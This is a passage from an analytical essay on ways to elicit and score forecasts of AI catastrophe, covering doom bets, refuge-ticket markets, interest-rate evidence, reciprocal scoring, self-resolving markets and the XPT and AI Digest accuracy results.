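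Let R be the repayment for each dollar the optimist pays, r the real return they could earn elsewhere and t the number of years. If the pessimist is certain to repay, the optimist breaks even when the probability of doom is

q = 1 − (1 + r)ᵗ / R.

At a 2% real return over 13 years, Caplan's $100 would have grown to $129, so he breaks even if the risk is 1 − 1.29/2, or about 35%. The bet therefore shows only that his estimate is below 35%, though it is probably far below, since he calls the worry "fanciful". Yudkowsky's estimate is just as hard to infer from the bet, because it depends on what a loan would have cost him. If he could have borrowed at 2% above inflation, he gains only if the risk exceeds 35%. If he would have had to pay 5.5% above inflation, he gains at almost any risk. Caplan regards the bet as mainly about whether real interest rates will stay below 5.5%.

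Greg Colbourn, an investor who is worried about AI, has since made two similar bets:

- In 2024, a donor to animal charities gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, he or they will owe €20,000, adjusted for inflation.
- Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports paying Colbourn $250 in return for $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by January 1, 2030.

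The shorter the bet, the less its meaning depends on interest rates. These are the break-even probabilities of doom for the optimist in the two older bets:

| Real return available elsewhere | Yudkowsky bet (13 years) | Colbourn's 2024 bet (3.67 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 4% | 17% | 42% |
| 5.5% | 0% | 39% |

An organiser who asks for the smallest repayment each optimist would accept may still learn little about how much risk they see. For $100 paid in 2017, at a 2% real return, someone who saw no risk would want $129 in 2030 and someone who saw a 3% risk would want $133. Raising the annual return by about 0.24 percentage points would make the same difference. Doubts about repayment matter even more. Colbourn's 2024 opponent put the annual risk of extinction at one in ten million but expected to receive only 90% of the benefit, so almost none of the 10%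 discount was due to AI.

### Is the bet just a loan?

For the pessimist, the 2017 bet is equivalent to borrowing $100 at about 5.5% a year above inflation. A bank couldn't collect after the end of the world either, so a pessimist who can borrow at a lower rate would do better with a bank loan. Caplan goes further in his 2026 post and argues that people who really expected AI to kill everyone would borrow heavily to enjoy their last years.

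One reply is that some pessimists can't get loans. Colbourn says a bank refused him a mortgage because his income was small and irregular, despite his assets. But he could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10% a year, while his 2024 bet costs him about 21% a year above inflation, so the objection seems right about the bet's finances. His main motive was to show publicly how seriously he takes the risk, which makes it harder to infer his beliefs from the bet's terms.

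Collateral is another difficulty, because a pessimist who receives $100 and locks up $200 to guarantee repayment has less to spend than before. Pledging something they can keep using, such as a house, would be better. Colbourn considered this but had heard that a court probably wouldn't enforce the contract.

The optimist pays first and, without collateral, has to trust the pessimist to repay. In a post on Econlib (2012), the economist Garett Jones called such a contract an "uninsurance policy" and suggested that for $1 today, a pessimist might repay $2 after 12 years with collateral, or perhaps $4 without it. If $2 is enough when repayment is certain, $4 is fair when the chance of repayment is one half. A default risk that large would make almost any belief about AI impossible to infer from the agreed repayment.

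Still, a pessimist's failure to borrow heavily is weak evidence that they don't believe what they say. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that the world will end within ten years, and can borrow at 6% above inflation, with the whole debt due at the end. The chance of never having to repay lowers the expected cost to about 3.7% a year above inflation. That gives them little reason to take on a huge debt, since they still expect an 80% chance of having to repay it. Many loans also require monthly payments long before the predicted catastrophe.

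### Assets that gain value before the end

A pessimist might instead buy an asset that gains value as a catastrophe approaches. Shares in the chip-maker Nvidia don't serve this purpose, because they are a bet on AI being important rather than deadly. Strange Loop Canon imagines asking a bank to create an "AI Collapse Linked Note", but concludes that people who expect doom without any warning have nothing to bet on. A bet needs a warning event before the catastrophe to trigger the payment.

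Hanson proposed letting people buy and sell places in a shelter. Overcoming Bias' *Refuge Markets* explains that traders need an asset that keeps its value until as close to the end as possible. A later version, Overcoming Bias' *Compare Refuge, Resort*, pairs each underground refuge with an equally basic resort nearby that offers little protection. People would trade tickets to each for particular future dates. The signal is the number of resort tickets needed to buy one refuge ticket, since interest rates and general wealth should affect both prices in much the same way.

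Suppose a week at the resort costs $500 and a week in the refuge costs $800. If the chance of a disaster that week doubles, the $300 premium should double too, and the ratio of the two prices should rise from 1.6 to 2.2. The size of the risk implied by the premium depends on how much buyers value a place in the refuge during a disaster. If they value it at $1 million, a $300 premium implies a 0.03% risk, but if they value it at $10 million, it implies 0.003%. The ratio is therefore better for comparing dates or policies than for estimating the risk itself. Hanson suggests selling tickets that are valid only if a government adopts a certain policy, to see whether traders think the policy makes disaster more likely.

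Hanson gives the example of a $2 million shelter that holds 36 people for four years, and accepts that ticket sales wouldn't cover the whole cost. A commenter objected that the authorities would confiscate the tickets in a crisis. Hanson argues in a later post that useful prices require only a substantial chance that ticket-holders will get in, provided that this chance doesn't depend much on the policy under comparison. *Futarchy xrisks and near misses* also raises the problem that a rational bettor profits only if the catastrophe happens. Being able to resell a ticket helps only if other people become more worried first.

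A sealed mine with years of food might protect people from an engineered pandemic, but perhaps not from AI systems that had taken control of the world above. This is probably the biggest limitation of using refuge tickets to forecast AI catastrophe, because if traders thought the refuge would be useless in a takeover, ticket prices wouldn't reflect that risk.

### Reading AI risk from interest rates

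Long-term bond prices already reflect expectations about the distant future. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that if people expected AI either to kill them or to make them very rich, they would save less, which would raise real interest rates. Because rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low, they concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly underestimating it.

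A simplified version of the theory is

real interest rate ≈ ρ + δ + γg − u.

Here ρ is people's ordinary impatience, δ is the annual chance of an outcome that makes savings worthless, and g is expected growth in consumption. γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and u reflects saving as a precaution against uncertainty. An extinction risk of 3% over ten years adds only 0.3 percentage points to the rate. If γ is 2, an extra 0.15 points of expected growth would add as much, so we can't tell from the rate whether investors expect disaster or prosperity.

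Critics doubt that even this much can be inferred from interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth takes different forms, so its effect on rates is unclear. Informed pessimists also have little reason to bet on higher rates if they expect to die before spending the profit, and their extra spending is too small to affect the world's capital markets. They could profit if other investors came to agree with them soon enough. Otherwise, rates depend mainly on what millions of ordinary savers believe.

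The best evidence so far points the opposite way from the simple theory. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studied US government bonds around 30 AI release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner.

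In the model, the average release corresponds to a fall of 0.049 percentage points in expected annual growth, or 0.098 percentage points in the annual probability of an extreme outcome, meaning either extinction or such abundance that savings no longer matter. If all 30 changes had lasted and come only from that probability, it would have fallen by about 2.9 percentage points. Investors would then have to have started with an estimate of at least 2.9% a year, which seems implausibly high.

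Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations, such as AI profits going to rich households that save more, or AI improving the government's finances and making its bonds safer. They also report that a follow-up study, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models anyone can download. Investors seem to react to AI news, but nobody can yet turn the reaction into a probability of catastrophe.

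### What an employer could use with staff

None of these methods would give an AI developer a usable estimate of extinction risk from its staff. With prepaid bets, employees would owe the company money, and it might have to collect from people who left years earlier. The answers would also depend more on each person's finances than on their beliefs about AI. Refuge tickets require a refuge and many traders, and interest rates give no information about what the company's staff know.

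For outcomes that leave survivors and resolve within about ten years, the employer can avoid most of the problem by funding the rewards itself, so that employees have no money locked up. If it pays them by a proper scoring rule instead of running a market, delay reduces the present value of every possible reward by the same proportion, so an honest forecast still has the highest expected reward. Delay does weaken the incentive, since at a discount rate of 5% a year a reward due in ten years is worth 61% of its face value, but the employer can make up for this by adding interest.

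The company should also pay people who have left. Suppose a serious incident has a 20% chance of happening. An employee expects a 50% chance of still working there afterwards if it happens, and a 90% chance if it doesn't. If only current staff get paid, the forecast with the best expected reward is 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.72), or about 12%. Paying in company shares would cause a similar bias, because an incident would probably reduce their value. Holding the reward money in safe bonds outside the company is better, because it will still be available if the company fails.

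The company could pay rewards to charity on the same terms, with each employee naming a charity. This would suit staff who dislike profiting from a correct forecast of disaster, though it may motivate others less than cash. The company should use a scoring rule to set the size of each donation, rather than the even odds that Long Bets requires, so that a forecast of 3% can earn a different amount from a forecast of 10%.

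## Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

Peer prediction scores each forecast by comparing it with other people's forecasts. An employer using this method can reward staff within days or months, however rare the event is and whether or not anyone would survive it. If the employer relied on outcomes instead, it could reward forecasts that resolve in ten years, but it could never pay anyone for correctly predicting extinction.

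Scoring forecasts against other forecasts can lead people to predict each other instead of the world. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, describes a game in which two players see the same picture and earn a reward if they label it the same way. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx", because the other player probably doesn't know the species. Similarly, an engineer who knows something unusual about a model's safeguards has a reason to leave it out of a forecast, because other forecasters probably don't know it. A good design has to ensure that the forecast that best predicts other people's forecasts is also the one that best predicts the world.

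### Two teams that predict each other

In reciprocal scoring, forecasters earn more the better they predict another group's median forecast. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose roughly this procedure:

1. The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and splits them into two teams that cannot communicate.
2. Members of each team share evidence and discuss the question.
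3. Each person predicts the median of the other team's forecasts.
4. The organiser works out both medians and pays each person according to the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median.

Here is an invented example in which six people forecast the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

| Forecaster | Forecast | Other team's median | Squared distance (lower is better) |
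|---|---|---|---|
| Team A, first member | 1% | 4% | 9 |
| Team A, second member | 3% | 4% | 1 |
| Team A, third member | 8% | 4% | 16 |
| Team B, first member | 2% | 3% | 1 |
| Team B, second member | 4% | 3% | 1 |
| Team B, third member | 5% | 3% | 4 |

The organiser can pay everyone the same day. For very small risks, comparing the logarithms of the forecasts would be better than using squared distance, which, like the Brier score, hardly distinguishes between tiny probabilities.

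It is less obvious why forecasters scored this way would do careful research. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if they all give the same number. Each number is an equilibrium, meaning that if everyone gives it, nobody gains by switching alone.

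Now suppose Anna always does the serious modelling, and Bob and Charlie know someone in the group does. They can match her answer only by doing the work too, so 500 million becomes the only equilibrium. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer people choose because they expect others to choose it.

The argument also requires a prize large enough to justify the effort and a shared belief that serious work leads everyone to the same answer. That belief is hard to defend for AI risk because superforecasters and AI experts remained far apart in the XPT. A forecaster paid to match the superforecasters should give a much lower probability of catastrophe than one paid to match the experts. Random assignment makes the two teams similar, but their answer still depends on whom the organiser recruited.

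Karger and colleagues discuss four ways the method could fail and suggest remedies:

| Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Forecasters expect the other team to be biased, and copy the bias | Recruit people with a record of accuracy |
| Someone ignores evidence that the other team probably hasn't seen | Use large teams that share what they find |
| Forecasters do little work | Require visible contributions, and let outside judges reward good reasoning |
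| Friends on opposite teams agree on their answers | Keep team membership anonymous, or use more than two teams |

The remedy for private evidence relies on many people searching separately. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But if only three employees are allowed to see a confidential test result, adding more people to the other team doesn't help.

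### How reciprocal scoring did in experiments

Karger and colleagues tested their method on questions with checkable answers. In June 2021, people recruited through Prolific, a website for research participants, forecast ten quantities, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices, for the end of that month. For each quantity they gave a median and four other percentiles. After exclusions, 1,284 people remained in three randomly assigned groups:

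- One group competed for $100 prizes for the forecasts closest to the outcomes.
- Another competed for the same prizes, but for the forecasts closest to those of a superforecaster panel.
- The control group could win the same amount in a lottery, whatever they forecast.

The researchers measured errors in standard deviations from the control group's average, so lower figures are better:

| Group | People | Median error, central forecast | Median error, all five percentiles | Median time |
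|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Scored against outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Scored against superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

For central forecasts, predicting the superforecasters' forecasts worked about as well as predicting the outcomes (p = .40). Across all five percentiles, it worked slightly worse (p = .03), producing about two-thirds as much improvement over the control group as predicting the outcomes did.

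These results are encouraging, but Lehmann points out that the experiment had participants predict the forecasts of a separate panel of superforecasters instead of having two groups predict each other's. Participants may have trusted the panel to be close to the truth, in which case they could simply do their best to predict the outcome. Staff who think their colleagues are wrong about AI risk don't have that reason to be honest. The outcomes were also less than a month away, so the experiment can't show how well the method works when nobody will ever learn the answer.

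A second study by Karger and colleagues did use two teams, each with about a dozen accomplished forecasters. In the summer of 2020, the teams spent two weeks predicting how many Americans would die of COVID-19 if the government immediately adopted each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. These questions can never resolve because the government did not adopt the policies as described. In ordinary conditional questions, forecasters may infer something from a government's decision to act, which can bias their forecasts. Asking about immediate adoption prevents this inference.

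The teams ranked the policies similarly by lives saved in 2020, with a rank correlation of 0.83. But their forecasts of deaths without any new policy were much too low. The combined median for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died that year by late September. Reciprocal scoring didn't correct the error, though it probably didn't cause it, since other forecasters were also too optimistic about 2020.

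The policy ranking is harder to check. Later research supported the teams' view that banning large gatherings had little effect, but found only weak evidence that stay-at-home orders worked, which the teams had ranked as the best single policy. Karger and colleagues note that the orders in those studies were often less strict than the one the teams considered.

In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they sometimes had not, and estimated that their reports and beliefs differed by about 15% on average. So most people didn't try to game the scoring, although the study lasted only two weeks and nobody had a career at stake.

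Lehmann also reports a 2025 study of low-probability events by Atanasov and colleagues, in which scoring people against a combination of others' forecasts improved accuracy as much as Brier scoring did. But Lehmann reviewed more than 25 peer-prediction methods and found the evidence too sparse and weak to recommend using them yet. One reason is that many are so complicated that participants can't see how honest forecasts improve their scores, though reciprocal scoring is easy to explain.

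According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the XPT participants who best predicted other participants' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Better forecasters may have been less worried, but the result could also arise because people often assume that others think as they do. Since most participants gave low probabilities, someone who was also unworried could predict them well without any special skill. Comparing people with similar risk estimates would be more informative, as would checking whether worried participants who predicted others well had lower estimates than worried participants who predicted badly.

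### A market that resolves itself

In Srinivasan and colleagues' self-resolving market, traders arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, combines them with what they know and gives a new probability. After each forecast, the market has a small, fixed chance of closing. When it closes, the organiser calculates payments using the final forecast in place of the outcome, except that the last few traders (k of them) receive a flat fee.

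If the previous forecast was q₀, the trader's own is q and the final one is r, the trader earns

r ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − q₀)].

This scoring method rewards traders for moving the forecast closer to its final value. Suppose a trader raises the probability of catastrophe from 2% to 4%, and the organiser pays $1,000 per point of score. If the final forecast is 5%, the trader gains about $15. If it is 1%, the trader loses about $13.

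The most important forecast comes from the last trader, who is paid a flat fee and would have no financial reason to be careful if they knew they were last. Closing the market at random keeps them from knowing. With a 2% chance of closing after each forecast and k set at 10, the market averages 50 traders, and each has an 82% chance of a payment that depends on accuracy.

### Why a later forecast can stand in for the truth

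The last trader has seen everyone else's forecasts, so they should know more than any earlier trader. If they are honest, your best forecast of their forecast is your own honest belief, because your probability now should equal the average of the probabilities you expect them to reach with more information. For example, if you think there is a 25% chance that new evidence will lead them to say 10%, and a 75% chance that it will lead them to say 2%, your own probability should be 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%, or 4%. If you thought the average would be higher, you would already have a reason to raise your estimate.

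Traders can raise their own scores by misleading the people who trade after them. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example in which the market starts at 50% and the first trader's private information should move it to either 49% or 99%. The next trader knows very little. If the first trader honestly says 49%, the next one says about the same, and the first trader scores −0.693 for agreement. If the first trader lies and says 99%, the next one believes it, and the first trader scores a much better −0.055, because confident forecasts that agree score higher than uncertain ones that agree.

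Putting k traders with information of their own between a trader and the final forecast makes such lies less effective, because later evidence gradually outweighs them. Srinivasan and colleagues prove a limit on how far a trader's own report can shift the final forecast they expect. For a simple case in which each trader has one private clue that points to either "yes" or "no", their formula gives these values of k:

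| How often each clue is right | k that limits the shift to 1 percentage point | k that limits it to 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11 | 16 |
| 70% | 45 | 71 |
| 60% | 149 | 262 |

A smaller k might work in practice, because these figures are worst-case guarantees. But a shift of one percentage point is large for a risk of around 3%, and private clues about extinction are surely weak. A developer with a few hundred willing forecasters could struggle to run even one such market.

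When k is large enough, each trader profits most by being honest if everyone else is honest. To guarantee this, the organiser needs to know how much the possible pieces of private information differ in what they imply. Without that knowledge, the organiser can still achieve approximate truthfulness, where no trader can expect to gain more than some small amount by lying. If the most a trader can expect to gain is 10 cents, most people probably won't bother to work out the best lie.

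The proof makes five assumptions:

- Traders are rational and indifferent to risk, and they know this about each other.
- They would all give the same probability if they had the same information.
- Different pieces of private information lead to different probabilities, so others can infer what a trader knows from their forecast.
- Once the true answer is fixed, one trader's private information says nothing about another's.
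- Every trader knows something useful, but nobody has overwhelming evidence.

AI risk violates at least two of these assumptions. XPT participants shared their evidence and still disagreed. Employees who read the same papers and attend the same meetings don't have independent information, so the fiftieth forecast may add very little to the first ten. Ordinary prediction markets also need independence to guarantee honesty, but traders who all make the same mistake still lose money when the outcome is known.

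A self-resolving market has other equilibria too. Traders could all repeat the opening forecast, but this is unattractive because the scoring rule would pay them nothing. A worse equilibrium is possible if the organiser, to pay people sooner, scores each trader against whoever comes a fixed, even number of places later. Traders could then alternate between 0% and 100%. Each would reverse the previous forecast and match the one used to score them, and the formula would pay them an infinite amount. Scoring everyone against one final forecast prevents this and limits the organiser's costs.

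Srinivasan and colleagues call for experiments, but two earlier studies tested simpler markets that resolve without an outcome. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, argue that the question is the only thing that stands out to every trader, so traders should take it at face value and bet as they would in an ordinary market. In their laboratory experiment, trading in the two kinds of market could be very similar. Ahlstrom-Vij (2020), in *Self-resolving information markets*, compared pairs of otherwise identical markets, one of each kind. Prices moved together more in these pairs than in randomly matched pairs, and the two kinds of market had practically the same average accuracy.

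So people don't necessarily stop thinking about the question when the outcome no longer affects their pay. But there are well-known published estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI, and these may stand out as much as the question itself.

### Forecasting next year's forecast

Another way to avoid waiting until 2100 is to predict what a panel will think next year. For example:

1. In January 2027, staff predict the median probability of AI catastrophe by 2100 that a named panel will give in December.
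2. They also make two conditional predictions of that median, one assuming that a certain warning sign appears by June 30 and one assuming that it doesn't.
3. In December, the panel answers. The organiser scores the overall prediction and the conditional prediction that applies.

Suppose the panel's current median is 3%. A forecaster gives the warning sign a 20% chance of appearing and expects the median to rise to 8% if it does and fall to 2.5% if it doesn't. The forecaster should then predict 0.2 × 8% + 0.8 × 2.5%, or 3.6%. If they trust the panel to become better informed and to weigh the evidence sensibly, 3.6% is also their estimate of the risk today. The developer has a risk estimate in January and can score it in December.

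The conditional predictions are probably the most useful part, because they let the organiser score people's views on what a warning sign means. If the sign appears in May and the panel says 5% in December, the prediction of 8% was too high and a colleague's 4% was closer. The result also tests an assumption behind the VOI scores, that panellists react to warning signs as much as they said they would.

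The organiser should score these predictions by squared error, because that rewards people for reporting the probability-weighted average of the possible results. If there is a 10% chance that the panel will say 20% and a 90% chance that it will say 2%, that average is 3.8%. Scoring by absolute error would make 2% the best answer, which doesn't reflect the 10% chance of a much higher result.

In principle, the 2027 panel could predict the 2028 panel's forecast, and so on to 2100, with everyone getting paid within a year. But each link leaves out the risk of extinction before the next panel answers, because a panel can answer only if its members are alive. If a 3% risk is spread evenly over the years to 2100, one link lowers the best forecast only to about 2.96%. Ten links lower it to about 2.6%, and a chain that runs to 2100 lowers it to zero. It is therefore better to use one link and ask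 the panel for its honest estimate of the whole risk, or to add an estimate of each year's risk back in.

Nobody seems to know how well people can predict such panels. Karger and colleagues' 2022 proposal suggests testing whether people's predictions of other forecasters' forecasts in one year anticipate the forecasts made one or two years later. They expect reciprocal scoring to slow the loss of accuracy over longer horizons, because quick feedback should make people more careful. In their sketch of how accuracy falls with lead time, the slower rate of decline (d = 0.9) is their guess for forecasters scored this way.

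The panel's forecasts may also barely change, as happened in the XPT, in which case predicting "the same as last time" would score well. An organiser should therefore compare each prediction with that simple rule and give more weight to years in which a warning sign appears. The same people should answer both times if possible, because a change in membership could move the panel's median more than any evidence does.

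### The pull of an obvious number

Paying people to match each other can make a published estimate too influential. Karger and colleagues model forecasters who care partly about being right and partly about the prize for matching the average. In their model, everyone reports the estimate they reach from their own research, and a larger prize improves accuracy by encouraging more research. But they assume that forecasters have no shared starting estimate.

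Adding one changes the result. Suppose everyone knows of a published figure of 1%, and one forecaster's private research points to 9%. The two deserve equal weight, so the honest estimate is 5%. All the forecasters are in a similar position, with research that the others can't see. If everyone responds in the best way to everyone else, this forecaster reports:

| Weight on being right | Weight on matching others | Report |
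|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 5% |
| 50% | 50% | 3.7% |
| 20% | 80% | 2.3% |
| 0% | 100% | 1% |

Each forecaster moves towards the published figure because they expect others to do the same, which gives everyone a reason to move further. A larger prize makes their forecasts less informative, unless it prompts enough extra research to outweigh this effect. As in the lynx problem, forecasters who care only about the prize all repeat a number they could have looked up.

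Sharing research within teams reduces the problem, since evidence that both teams are likely to find no longer counts as private. The sequential market also helps, because later traders see each forecast and can learn from it. An organiser could also ask each person for both their own forecast and the median they expect from the other team. Only the second earns a reward, but a large gap between the two shows that the person disagrees with the crowd. In the 2022 proposal, Karger and colleagues recommend a similar pairing for every question that will take years to resolve.

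### Manipulation without an outcome

In an ordinary market, someone who pushes the price the wrong way loses money when the question resolves, and other traders can profit by pushing it back. If payments depend on the final price instead of the outcome, a manipulator who moves the price can make money and also get the forecast they wanted. This is a serious problem at an AI developer, where a forecast might affect a release and some staff have a strong interest in the result.

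Choosing the final trader at random helps, because a manipulator can't know when to act. If five of 100 traders are manipulators and each trader is equally likely to be last, the chance that one of them determines the payments is 5%. But other traders will take even that chance into account. Suppose the five always say 90%, 20 honest traders always say 3%, and the remaining 75 say whatever they expect the final forecast to be. Their forecast, e, must satisfy

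e = 0.05 × 90% + 0.20 × 3% + 0.75e,

which gives about 20%. The 75 have no wish to deceive anyone, but they multiply the manipulators' influence because nothing in their pay depends on the true risk. If all 95 of the others always said 3%, the average final forecast would be about 7%.

Srinivasan and colleagues suggest putting k trusted forecasters at the end, if the organiser has them, which gives everyone else a reason to be honest. They also recommend averaging several final forecasts to reduce the effect of uninformed traders, although this would not remove manipulators' effect on the average. Trusted forecasters seem the better protection, but the result depends heavily on who chooses them, so managers with a stake in the release should not make that choice.

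Random checks, like those in replication markets, are a better option for questions that are possible but very expensive to check. A developer could ask staff to predict the results of 50 costly safety tests, run five chosen at random, and pay staff only for their predictions on those five. Lehmann notes that a proper scoring rule would still reward honesty. This doesn't help with questions about extinction, which no one could check however much they spent.

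### What agreement is evidence of

If two separate teams both give a median of about 3%, the answer probably doesn't depend much on chance differences between the teams or on one persuasive member. This is useful because individual forecasts of extinction differ by many orders of magnitude. If the teams disagree, at least one median is unreliable, and the organiser can compare the teams' arguments to find out why.

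Agreement between two teams is much weaker evidence that the answer is right, because the teams may share the same mistakes. Suppose each team's forecast has a typical error of 10 points. If the errors are independent, averaging the forecasts cuts the typical error to about 7 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging cuts it only to about 9.7. Two teams from the same company, with the same training data, test results and office conversations, are probably closer to the second case.

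Karger and colleagues argue that forecasters with strong records have little reason to expect one another to be biased. That is a good reply for questions similar to those they have forecast well, but it is less convincing for AI extinction, since short-run accuracy in the XPT did not correlate with beliefs about existential risk. A forecaster who thinks everyone else is too complacent still scores better by predicting the complacent answer.

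Karger and colleagues (2022) accept that agreement between forecasters may reflect shared misconceptions. They would trust scores based on other people's forecasts only where the scores reduce noise or bias, or help to predict outcomes that people can check. A developer can test whether they help to predict outcomes by using questions that resolve within a year and scoring the same staff against both their colleagues' forecasts and the outcomes. If the people who best predict their colleagues also best predict the outcomes, their views deserve more weight on similar questions. If two separate groups, each paid to predict the other's forecasts, both put the risk of extinction at about 3%, the developer could truthfully report that they agreed, but not that the risk is about 3%.

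## Checking whether near-term questions track catastrophic risk

A developer that wants to learn about catastrophe from near-term questions could be relying on either of two claims. The first is that people who forecast next year accurately are also more credible about 2100. The developer needs this claim to decide whose risk estimates to trust. The second is that the answer to a near-term question is itself evidence about catastrophe, no matter who predicted it. The developer needs this claim to decide which results should worry it. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, an answer could be evidence about catastrophe even if nobody was able to predict it.

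### Are accurate forecasters more credible about catastrophe?

The XPT provides the best evidence on the claim about people. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, on subjects including bioweapons, renewable energy, nuclear weapons and AI benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares participants' accuracy on these questions with their forecasts of catastrophic risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were also almost equally accurate.

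Neither group expected AI to improve as fast as it did. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (contest problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
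| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on the AI questions and were more worried about AI, but their better record is only limited evidence that their worries deserve more trust. If the four outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts by a likelihood ratio of about 65. But all four depended largely on how fast language models would improve, so they are closer to one observation than to four. The ratio for a single typical question in the table is only about 3.

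Superforecasters were more accurate than experts on climate technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and experts did so by more. Perhaps experts expect faster change in their own fields than superforecasters do, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate.

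Accurately forecasting the speed of AI progress also does not imply accurately forecasting its danger. Even assuming AGI would arrive by 2070, the XPT's superforecasters gave only a 1% chance of extinction by 2100. A superforecaster can therefore accept being wrong about benchmarks and still think the risk is much lower than the experts estimated.

### Why the missing correlation proves little

The XPT result doesn't show that accuracy is irrelevant to judging catastrophe, because scores on 38 questions contain a lot of luck. Luck shrinks a correlation:

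observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that reflects skill).

If skill accounts for a quarter of the variation, the observed correlation is half the true one. With 169 participants, chance alone could produce a correlation of about 0.15 in either direction, so a true correlation of 0.3 could go undetected. If skill accounts for only a tenth, even a true correlation of 0.45 could go undetected. Skill's actual share is unknown, but the median of all the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which suggests that individual forecasts were noisy.

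The resolved questions may also have been poorly suited to distinguishing between the two sides. Karger and colleagues report that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme long-range forecasts but not especially extreme short-range ones. If worried and unworried people give similar answers about 2024, they will get similar scores, regardless of who is right about 2100. The pattern could reflect the weaker accountability that Tetlock blames for errors in distant forecasts, or an honest disagreement about what happens once AI is much more capable.

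Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule also puts the risk of extinction at zero, but its success on questions about carbon capture is no reason to believe that forecast.

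A smaller study tested accuracy on a subject closer to the feared outcome. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report on 77 forecasters who predicted the results of a trial on whether language models help novices with laboratory biology. The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median estimate was 0.3% for all forecasters and 0.18% for the fifth who predicted the trial most accurately. That difference is small compared with the disagreement within the top fifth, where the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.01% to 0.725%. Ten of the 15 people in the top fifth were superforecasters, so their lower median may reflect how superforecasters differ from the others rather than accuracy on the trial.

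More XPT questions will resolve in 2030, including several on AI and its effects on the economy. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. Those results will test forecasts made eight years ahead, which are more relevant to forecasts for 2100 than those made two or three years ahead. For now, a developer has no good reason to give extra weight to an employee's extinction estimate because the employee forecasts benchmarks well, but can't rule out that the estimate deserves it.

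### Predicting scores and predicting consequences

The AI Digest's 2025 survey shows that people can forecast AI test results well and still misjudge what happens outside the tests. Its 421 respondents were mostly early in their careers, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

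| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

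The benchmark forecasts were good, apart from the one for Cybench. Some respondents thought that developers would avoid publishing high hacking scores, and others didn't extend the existing trend. The revenue forecast was much worse. The survey gave an outdated starting figure, but that explains only part of the error. Respondents often assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and even tripling the end-of-2024 figure of about $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, far below the result.

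The forecasts of OpenAI's risk levels were also poor. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the level would rise for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three rose, so the forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to say much about skill, but the largest error was on the last category, which is the most closely related to mass death.

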